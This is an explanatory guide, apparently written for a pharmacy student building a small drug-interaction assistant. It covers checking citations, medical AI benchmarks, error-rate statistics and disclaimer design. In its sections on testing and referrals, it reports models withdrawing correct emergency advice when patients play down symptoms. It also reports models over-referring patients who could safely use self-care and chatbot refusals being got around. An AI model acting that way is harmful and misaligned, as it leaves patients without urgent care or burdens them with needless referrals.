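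2. Fetch the abstract from the same record, along with any retraction notice. If there is no abstract, the program puts the citation on a list to read by hand.
3. Split the answer into claims. For example, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding with warfarin, especially in the stomach, and paracetamol is a safer choice" contains three, and an abstract may back only one of them. A language model can do the splitting. The student should also count the claims that have no citation.
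4. Run a verifier on each claim with its abstract. The models from Jin and colleagues are free and small enough for the student's own computer. They treat a score of +1, partial agreement, as support, but for questions about drug safety the student should send those to the reading pile too, because the unsupported part may be the dose.
5. Read a random sample of whole answers by hand, including citations the verifier passed. Reading only the flagged ones would never reveal what it misses.

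People are most likely to skip the last step, which takes perhaps a few evenings for 100 citations. A pharmacy student can do it competently, though not perfectly. Even the trained annotators who checked data for Jin and colleagues often disagreed with their own group's final verdict. Asking a classmate to label the same citations independently would show how many verdicts are matters of opinion.

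The checks can also run live. The VerifAI system shows supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in orange and contradicted ones in red. A live check like this runs a second model for every question, which may be slow on a free account. It takes less computing to have the model quote a sentence from the abstract with each citation. The program can then search the abstract for that sentence and remove the citation if it isn't there.

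### What an abstract leaves out

A verifier that reads only abstracts flags some claims that the full paper supports, such as a dose or a side effect that appears only in a table. It also passes some claims that the full paper would undermine, for example when the study excluded patients over 75 and the abstract omits this.

Jin and colleagues applied their verifier to 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% of the cited papers as contradicting the guideline's statement. Two people reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32 as misattributions, more than half of them about whether a treatment works. The remaining cases included model errors, poorly worded claims and statements that could not be settled from the title and abstract. The confirmed cases show that human experts attach the wrong paper to a claim, so zero misattributions is an unrealistic target for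 the student.

Some papers have no abstract to check. Košprdić and colleagues started with about 36.8 million PubMed records and kept 25.5 million after removing those with empty abstracts.

The verifier also doesn't assess the quality of the study. A claim can match an abstract perfectly even if the study had 12 participants or a serious design flaw. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The procedure above answers the first two. For the third, the student could show each study's type and year, which are in its PubMed record, beside the citation.

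A citation check cannot find a missing warning, because every sentence in the answer may be well supported. Finding the omission requires comparing the answer with what a correct one must contain.

### Citations and trust

Readers often treat a citation as proof, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its presence alone can give a false sense of validation. Few visitors will open the paper when they already have a convenient answer, and those who do may find a paywall or a specialist abstract in a language they don't read well.

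The quality of an answer's references is also weak evidence of whether the answer is right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 reached expert level on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source, in both correct and incorrect answers. Ekenci and Altan found that nearly all of ChatGPT's sources were authoritative by 2026, but four of the eight answers that were misleading or incorrect in 2024 were still misleading. Neither study measured how much readers trusted the answers, so the effect on trust is a plausible inference.

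If the student's checks show that many citations don't support the sentences they're attached to, it would be more honest to stop attaching them. The page could instead list the five abstracts under a heading such as "Papers the search found". A pharmacist would still have papers to start from, and the page would no longer imply that a paper supports each sentence.

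## Testing a medical assistant before release

Citation checks don't find missing warnings, so the publisher also has to test the assistant's answers. Researchers have built several kinds of tests for medical models, and a model that does very well on one can do alarmingly badly on another.

### Exams and graded conversations

Multiple-choice exams take the least work because a program can mark them, but the best-known one, MedQA, no longer separates the strongest models. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence, became the first to get every MedQA question right. Small models still differ widely, with the 4-billion-parameter models compared earlier scoring between 51% and 77%, so the student can use MedQA to reject a weak base model.

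HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of realistic health conversations. For each one, doctors wrote a list of criteria and assigned points to them, with negative points for harmful content. A second model grades the assistant's answer against these criteria. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

A made-up rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 10 points for warning about serious bleeding, 5 for telling the visitor to ask a pharmacist and 3 for naming an alternative painkiller. An answer that only warns about bleeding earns 10 of 18 points, or 56%, and an answer that does everything except warn about bleeding earns 44%. Those scores are close, but only the second answer could put someone in hospital. An average score over thousands of conversations doesn't show how many answers left out the warning.

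OpenAI has since added harder versions, and in September 2026 it released a separate test for mental health conversations, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The table gives recent leading scores. The HealthBench, Hard and Consensus figures are for GPT-6 Astra and come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two rows are for Clarus, a model from the medical information company Medscape.

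| Test | Content | Score | Date | Does it still separate leading models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions with four options | 100 | September 2026 | No |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 58.3 | September 2026 | Barely |
| HealthBench Consensus | Criteria that several doctors agreed on | 95.5 | September 2026 | No |
| HealthBench Hard | The most difficult conversations | 36.6 | September 2026 | Yes |
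| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' own tasks | 85.0 | November 2026 | Yes |
| NOHARM v2 | Harmful errors in medical recommendations | 88.6 | November 2026 | Yes |

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. Its last five models scored between 55.8 and 58.3 on that test, and between 51.8 and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, the test partly consists of conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's models, so the scores are not success rates in ordinary use.

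Long answers also score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts its scores for length. GPT-5.5's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment cut its score from 57.2 to 51.8. A publisher could raise an unadjusted score just by making the assistant's answers longer.

Small models still have room to improve on HealthBench. OpenAI reports that the open model gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 42.5 on the main test and 10.8 on the hard version. The student's model is much smaller, so running HealthBench would probably confirm that it is weak. That is worth knowing, but few of HealthBench's conversations concern drug interactions.

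### Tests built around harm

A better starting point for the student is a test that counts dangerous errors separately. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. It lists 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Specialists rated how much harm would follow from taking each inappropriate action and from omitting each appropriate one. The researchers ran 31 models on the cases, ten times each with two prompts.

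The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases, and the worst two made about 40. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommended reassurance and nothing else. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than either of the two worst models, although their errors affected fewer patients.

About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Anyone who checks answers by reading them is more likely to notice a wrong sentence than a missing one. The best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten doctors who worked through 30 of the cases without AI.

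The NOHARM study found no significant correlation between a model's safety score and its score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Larger models weren't significantly safer either. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones do better on the revised test, NOHARM v2. Medscape lists its closest rivals on that test at 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, reports 86.15% for its LiSA system on what appears to be the same measure, which weights each error by the harm it could cause.

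These tests took dozens of specialists. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a smaller test, in which doctors put 222 questions from patients to four chatbots and judged all 888 answers. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe. All four chatbots are now out of date, but a few people could copy the method.

### Emergencies

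Some users of any medical assistant will have an emergency, whatever the publisher built it for. The best-known test of how an assistant responds to emergencies looked at ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios, each in two versions, with symptoms only or with test results added. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, producing 960 answers. In each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

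In the scenarios with one clearly correct option, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 93% of semi-urgent answers but only 48% of emergency answers. In 33 of 64 emergency answers (52%), it advised seeing a doctor in a day or two. It also told 65% of people who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it never sent any of them to an emergency department.

The 52% figure should be read with caution because all 64 answers came from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, with all 5 in the version that included test results. When the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it was never wrong in 128 answers, which brought the error rate across all six emergencies to 17%. The study gives strong evidence that ChatGPT Health dangerously mishandles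 emergencies that develop gradually, but much weaker evidence about how often it misses emergencies in general.

In one scenario, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which had nothing to do with the danger. An assistant that responds correctly when its publisher tests one phrasing of an emergency may therefore fail on another.

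Press reports overstated some of the results. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* (2026) reported that 64.8% of patients at no real risk were directed to immediate care, but most of them were only advised to book an appointment. It also reported that ChatGPT Health was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms if a friend had done so. That figure, 11.7, is an odds ratio for any change of advice in borderline cases, and the changes went in both directions. Their frequency rose from 3.3% to 13.3%.

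OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*, OpenAI told NBC News that the tool is designed for back-and-forth questions rather than a single response to a fixed scenario. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that doctors found fewer missed warning signs in answers from its newer GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other doctors. That comparison used OpenAI's own conversations and reviewers and didn't rerun the asthma scenario.

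OpenAI's objection is partly fair, because a person having an asthma attack can answer follow-up questions and the study allowed none. Researchers at Oxford had already tested the separate question of whether a real conversation improves the advice.

### The model alone and people using it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. Participants received up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of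 the control group used a search engine or a trusted site, usually that of the National Health Service.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without a person in between. The table shows how often each step produced at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
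| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened because the models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and participants were bad at picking the right one. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone identified the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

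In one case, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants didn't predict any of this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results in a scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

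The study is limited because its models date from 2024 and its participants were paid volunteers reading about an illness rather than people who felt ill. Newer models ask better follow-up questions, which should shrink the first drop. It's less clear that they help people choose among several suggestions.

The first step is probably less of a problem for the student's assistant than for a symptom checker, since a question about a drug interaction needs only two drug names. But visitors will still leave out a third medicine or fail to name one, as in "is Advil ok with my dad's blood thinner", and they may remember only the reassuring half of the answer.

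### What a clean test proves

If the student writes 300 questions, reads every answer and finds no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is still about 1 in 100. If the true rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of finding no serious error in *n* answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

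The demo answers 1,000 questions a month, so it could still make up to 10 serious errors a month. The real number may be zero, but the test is too small to rule out 10.

The kind of question matters as much as the number. If the 300 questions have the same mix as the visitors' questions, only about 15 concern a dangerous combination. Fifteen correct answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 18% on such questions, or 9 of the 50 the demo receives each month. If all 300 questions concern dangerous combinations and the assistant answers them all correctly, the upper bound falls to 1%, or about one wrong answer every two months. The test takes the same work either way, so the student should use mostly dangerous questions and keep some harmless ones to catch an assistant that calls everything dangerous.

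Each serious error found in testing raises the upper bound on the serious error rate. One in 300 answers gives a bound of about 4.7/n, or 1.6%, and two give about 6.3/n, or 2.1%. The student's existing test had 16 wrong answers out of 200, and nobody has sorted them by severity. If four of them called a dangerous combination safe, that would be 2% of answers, or about 20 a month at the demo's traffic, and the claim "92% accurate" would not distinguish them from minor errors.

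After fixing an error, the student needs to test the assistant on new questions, because rerunning the old ones mostly shows that the fix worked on them. Writing new sets until the assistant passes one without errors is also misleading, though less so. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 300-question test the first time and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests.

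### Repeated and similar questions

The 3/n rule assumes that every question is a separate draw. Suppose that the 300 questions are really 60 dangerous pairs of drugs in five wordings each. An assistant that gets one wording of the warfarin and ibuprofen question right will probably get the other four right too, so they add little. Statisticians allow for this with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

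where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 questions are worth 100 and the bound rises to 3%. With ρ = 1 they are worth 60 and the bound is about 5%.

A test with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count only distinct drug pairs. Even these overlap, since warfarin with ibuprofen and warfarin with naproxen are dangerous for the same reason. In the ChatGPT Health study, 64 emergency answers came from two illnesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for this grouping in their statistics, but no correction can make two illnesses representative of all emergencies.

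Asking the assistant the same question several times can expose unreliable answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can be right in one run and wrong in the next. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it and ten runs have a 65% chance. Repeated runs reveal almost nothing about questions outside the test, so the publisher should repeat perhaps the 30 most dangerous questions ten times each and report those results separately.

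### When another model does the grading

A large model can work as a grader when a publisher has hundreds of answers to check. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But that grader had doctors' rubrics to follow. A publisher who simply asks a model whether an answer is safe is relying on the model's own medical knowledge.

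The upper bound on the rate of serious errors is also higher if the grader misses some of them. If the grader catches a share *s* of serious errors and flags nothing in *n* answers, the bound is about 3/(n × s). For 300 questions, that is 1% if the grader catches every serious error, 1.25% if it catches 80%, and 2% if it catches 50%.

The larger danger is that the grader makes the same mistakes as the assistant. If the large model that wrote the student's training answers also grades the test, it will approve its own mistakes, such as treating a drug as safe because its label doesn't mention a risk. For those errors *s* could be close to zero, so a clean result would not be evidence that the assistant avoids them. The student should at least use a different company's model as the grader and check it against answers with planted errors. For instance, 50 answers with the warning removed would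 show fairly quickly whether it detects omissions.

Reading the answers is affordable at this scale anyway. At a minute and a half each, 300 answers take seven and a half hours.

### A plan that one person can afford

The plan starts with a written scope. The student might write that the assistant answers questions about two named medicines sold in the United States, for adults who aren't pregnant, and doesn't advise on doses, symptoms or stopping a medicine. The scope determines which questions belong in the test. It also shows that the claim "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together" is too broad, because many visitors take more than two medicines.

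The test set could look like this:

| Questions | Number | What counts as a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pairs, each one different | 300 | Calls the pair safe or leaves out the warning |
| Pairs with no important interaction | 100 | Tells the visitor to avoid a medicine they need |
| Emergencies | 50 | Does not send the visitor to urgent care |
| Questions outside the scope | 50 | Answers anyway |

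An emergency question might be "My dad has taken both for a week and his stools have gone black", which suggests bleeding in the gut. The test should include several versions of it, one with irrelevant reassuring details, given the effect of blood results on the crisis banner. Publishers whose assistants take descriptions of symptoms can borrow from Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a public test with 900 synthetic patients. It includes 260 harmless cases to catch a model that treats every case as urgent.

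The test questions must not be in the model's training data. The student should write them after training is finished and not take them from a public set, which the base model may have been trained on. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios for this reason. Perhaps 100 of the dangerous pairs should include a drug that the student held back from training. The student should also keep the questions off the internet afterwards, or the next base model may be trained on them.

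The student should write down the pass mark before running any tests, for example no serious failure among the dangerous pairs and emergencies. Two pharmacists, perhaps lecturers, should then independently judge about 100 answers each without seeing the student's verdicts, which takes each of them two and a half hours. The answers should include every one the student was unsure about and a random sample of the rest. If the pharmacists disagree often, the definition of a serious failure is too vague. Three doctors in the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely on the correct answers, but they worked from published guidelines for each case, so the student should give the pharmacists guidelines too.

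Finally, about ten people who aren't clinicians should try the demo with an invented situation, such as a father on warfarin with a sore knee, and not with their own medicines. The student watches what they type and then asks what they would do. A misunderstanding that affects one user in five has an 89% chance of showing up at least once among ten people. Ten people are too few to measure how common the problem is, but exams and simulated patients can't replace this test.

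Writing and reading 500 questions and answers takes about 30 hours in all, which is more than building the assistant took.

### Reporting the results

Two reporting guidelines list what readers need to judge such a test. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a checklist for studies that build, adapt or evaluate language models in health care. CHART, from the same year, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both are for journal articles, and much of their content, such as the sections on funding and abstract structure, doesn't fit a hobbyist's model card. Neither sets a performance standard, so a publisher could follow them fully and still release a dangerous assistant.

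The card should identify the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the settings, the document collection and the date of the test. It should also state where the questions came from, who judged the answers and their qualifications, what counted as a failure, and how many answers failed in each group. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their questions and answers. The student shouldn't publish questions that will be reused in later tests, but can give a few examples.

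An honest entry for the invented assistant might read as follows:

> Version 1.1 was tested on 12 December 2026. On 300 questions, each about a different dangerous drug pair, 24 answers (8%) wrongly called the pair safe or left out the warning. On 50 questions about emergencies, 9 answers did not advise urgent care. One pharmacy student marked all the answers, and two pharmacists checked 100 of them. This model should not be used to decide whether to take medicines together.

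These figures are invented, but they aren't pessimistic for a model with 3 billion parameters. A good test will most likely find a list of failures, in which case the 3/n bound doesn't apply. With 50 dangerous questions a month, an assistant that fails on 8% of them would mislead about four visitors a month.

### Whether this asks too much

People who make free tools have little spare time, and 30 hours of testing plus favours from two pharmacists will put many of them off. Some will publish without testing or a model card, since an untested assistant with no card looks better than one whose card lists 24 failures. Others will abandon a useful tool. The best models in the NOHARM study gave safer advice than general doctors, and a person with no pharmacist nearby may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none.

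That argument is strongest where people have no good alternative, such as in a clinic without a reliable internet connection or among speakers of a language that larger models handle badly. The student's visitors have an alternative, because anyone who can open the demo can also open the free version of ChatGPT, which runs a far stronger model, so they lose little if the student takes another month.

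The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on the scope. A thousand medicines make about 500,000 possible pairs, so the student can test only a sample. If the assistant covers only warfarin paired with each of the 60 most common non-prescription medicines, the student can test all 60 pairs. The 3/n rule then no longer limits what the student knows about the pairs, though the model can still fail on unusual wordings. A pharmacist could also approve 60 fixed answers in an afternoon. The model would then only have to recognise which product the visitor means, and the program would print the approved text.

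Such an assistant would be less impressive, and it would not answer a visitor who asks about lithium. The student could add lithium later, which would mean checking another 60 pairs.

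## Disclaimers, referrals and refusals

An assistant that covers only warfarin will still get questions about lithium, and some visitors will type in symptoms instead of drug names. The publisher has to tell these people what the assistant can't do. Four kinds of message can do that, though people often call all of them "the disclaimer".

A notice on the page, such as "For education only. Not medical advice.", reaches visitors before they ask anything and should affect whether they use the assistant. A disclaimer inside an answer, such as "I'm an AI, not a pharmacist", should make the reader rely less on that answer. A referral should lead the reader to contact someone, perhaps a pharmacist today or an ambulance now. A refusal leaves the reader with nothing to act on and a reason to look elsewhere.

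An answer can contain a disclaimer, referral or refusal and still need another of the three. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, therefore grades disclaimers separately from deflection, which it rates on a scale from a direct answer to no medical content. Studies can seem to contradict each other when they count different kinds of message.

### What models do by default

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou gave commercial models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, in early 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor did not count. Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to the questions,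 compared with 0.97% for models released in 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to mental health questions. It included a disclaimer in 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, the student's subject. Models from all four years averaged 2.5% on those questions, so they had few disclaimers to drop on this subject.

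For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% among 2023 models to 1.05% among 2025 models. The second figure looks wrong, because their figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%. One of those models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The 1.05% figure may have a misplaced decimal point.

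Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, also counted referrals but found very different results. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, and more urgent cases got more pressing advice. However, a doctor and a psychologist had judged that 77 of the 227 patients could safely start with self-care or wait, and three of the four models still told most of those patients to see a doctor.

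The newest measurements, from November 2026, cover mental health. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues described 19 cases to 41 models for *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), once each in the words of a clinician, a relative and the patient. The models recommended a professional in 85% of 35,055 answers and disclaimed their own qualifications in 11%. The table gives these percentages for some of the models when the patient was asking.

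| Model | Recommends a professional | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99 | 91 |

A language model produced the counts. In a sample of 200 answers, it found a recommendation to see a professional in 85%, while human readers found one in 74%, so the figures in the middle column are probably somewhat too high.

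Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, two open models that a hobbyist could use, often refer patients but rarely include disclaimers. Fine-tuning either model on examples that contain no referrals will probably make it refer patients less often, just as fine-tuning weakens refusals.

Refusals and medical disclaimers from a company's chatbot aren't dependable either. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that they depended more on which chatbot the researchers asked, and when, than on the health complaint.

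### Whether people heed warnings

Warnings matter more if people cannot spot bad answers themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated 44% of GPT-3's answers as low in accuracy. About 100 people tried to tell which answers came from doctors and which from GPT-3, and were right about half the time.

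A second group of about 100 people rated answers without knowing whether an AI or a doctor had written them. They judged the low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the time, and were about equally willing to follow either. The participants were imagining that they were patients, and they found the doctors' answers harder to understand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clear writing makes errors harder to notice than that people would trust a chatbot over their own doctor.

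Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found people better at noticing errors. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants trusted wrong advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% of them, depending on the answer, still thought it was accurate.

Seven of the 15 answers had a disclaimer. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for those seven and from 41% to about 88% for the others. The highest figure in each group was for wrong advice that most participants had recognised as wrong, so they were probably reacting to the advice rather than to any disclaimer. The study can't show whether disclaimers make people more likely to seek a second opinion, because the answers with and without them differed in other ways and everyone saw the answers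 in the same order.

Experiments that change only the warning are more informative. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner, and some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of those also read that this harms relationships. Both warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people who saw them were about as sure that they had been right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to make up.

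Flattery about a quarrel may affect people differently from a wrong fact about a drug. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which concerns health questions, warnings about risk also lowered trust, including willingness to follow the advice. People's confidence in their own decisions about when to rely on the advice stayed high and didn't change significantly.

Lower trust can put visitors in more danger, for example if it leads them to doubt a correct warning that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. The student needs visitors to doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones, and telling people to be careful doesn't seem to achieve that. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of an AI's advice. Only one experiment showed a benefit, and overall the instruction made no difference to performance.

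The most encouraging result is a small one from *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over saw screenshots of a chatbot's advice on everyday matters, and half of them also saw source labels and a note recommending that they check authoritative sources. That half reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but about the same intention to rely on the advice. The labels were generic ones like "authoritative source A" with no actual source behind them, which publishers should not copy.

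Moving a disclaimer or making it bold may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested small text, bold text and a banner with 52 people and found no significant difference in how much they felt the disclaimer had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.23 to 3.40 for the rest. One participant said a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits.

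### Ignored warnings and missing ones

One argument against putting the same warning on every answer is that people stop noticing it. *Project Hermes* (2026) reports that health professionals override 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts and similar notifications. These professionals are trained to understand the alerts, so a visitor who sees "consult a professional" under every answer is unlikely to pay more attention than they do.

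The opposing argument is that leaving the warning out makes the assistant look more authoritative. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the MIT study, said removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and increases use. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer for a similar reason.

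The experiments support part of each argument. Comparing a banner with no banner tests the effect of adding or removing it, so the null result for "This chatbot is AI, not human" counts against both the claim that such a line protects people and the claim that dropping it misleads them. Warnings that describe a particular risk lower trust, so omitting them probably makes people more trusting. None of these experiments followed people for months, though people might take that long to stop noticing a warning.

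If every answer in the invented demo carries a warning, 50 of the month's 1,000 warnings, or one in 20, concern a real danger. Suppose instead that the program warns only when it detects a dangerous combination, and that it catches 46 of the 50 but wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 questions. About one warning in three would then be real, giving visitors a much better reason to take it seriously. But four people with a dangerous combination would see no warning, and may well conclude that the combination is safe.

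The student can reduce that risk by pairing a selective warning with a short permanent notice that a missing warning doesn't mean the drug combination is safe. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people looking for information, similarly gives credit for a prominent, specific disclaimer when the answer stands in for professional judgement, and for leaving the disclaimer out when none is needed. A disclaimer is needed for "Can my father take ibuprofen with warfarin?" but not for "What does warfarin do?"

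### Referrals that people can act on

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on where to seek care, cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. "Consult a healthcare professional" leaves them to make that decision without help. A useful referral states whom to contact, how soon and why.

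Referrals often set vague conditions. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests AI in online consultations, scores "if it doesn't get better, then go" as no referral when the patient needs to be seen in person. Patients may not follow even a clear referral. In one study included in the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have found care elsewhere.

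*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of other cases. An assistant shouldn't send everyone to hospital, but when it answers questions about drug interactions, a false alarm usually leads to a phone call to a pharmacist, while a missed danger can put someone in hospital. The student should therefore accept quite a few false alarms.

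Models also withdraw correct referrals. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but when the patient played the symptom down ("literally just a tiny amount") without adding new medical information, they lowered the urgency and ended the conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar weakness in ChatGPT Health, whose crisis messages appeared more often when a suicidal person described no specific method than when they described one.

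The student should therefore not leave emergency referrals to the model. The program can search each question for phrases such as "black stools", "vomiting blood" or "took too many" and print a fixed message above the answer when it finds one. The message should then stay on the page for the rest of the conversation. Some alarms will be false, because iron tablets also turn stools black, and the search will miss unusual wordings. The student could count the misses by running the search on the emergency questions in the test set.

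### What a refusal costs

Refusing is the only one of the four messages that reliably keeps a wrong answer from the reader, but it withholds right answers too. Flathers and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem with lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with FDA approval for binge-eating disorder. When a clinician asked an open question about treatment, the models recommended it in 92% of answers, compared with 18% when the patient asked. Some patients will be glad not to hear about drugs first, but others won't learn that a treatment exists.

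People also get around refusals. In the homeopathy study, researchers often got recommendations from chatbots that had at first refused to give them. People are probably less tempted to work around a narrow refusal that gives its reason than a blanket one, though these studies didn't test that. The student could refuse questions about doses, stopping a medicine and drugs outside the collection, and answer the rest. When there may be an emergency, a refusal must still include a referral, because someone who has taken too many tablets and reads only "I can't help with that" loses time and isn't told where to get help.

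### Two versions of the student's text

The table compares generic wording with specific wording for the invented assistant. The error rate is the invented test result from the model card above.

| Message | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the page | For education only. Not medical advice. | This demo covers interactions between two medicines in adults who are not pregnant. In a test on 300 dangerous pairs in December 2026, it missed the danger in 24 (about 1 in 12). Do not use it to decide that a combination is safe. It cannot advise on doses, symptoms or stopping a medicine. |
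| Disclaimer in the answer | I am an AI and can make mistakes. | The search found no paper on these two medicines together. That does not mean they are safe together. |
| Referral | Please consult a healthcare professional. | Ask a pharmacist before taking any more ibuprofen. Do not stop warfarin unless a doctor tells you to. Call emergency services now (911 in the US, 999 in the UK, 112 in the EU) if you vomit blood, have black stools or have hit your head. |
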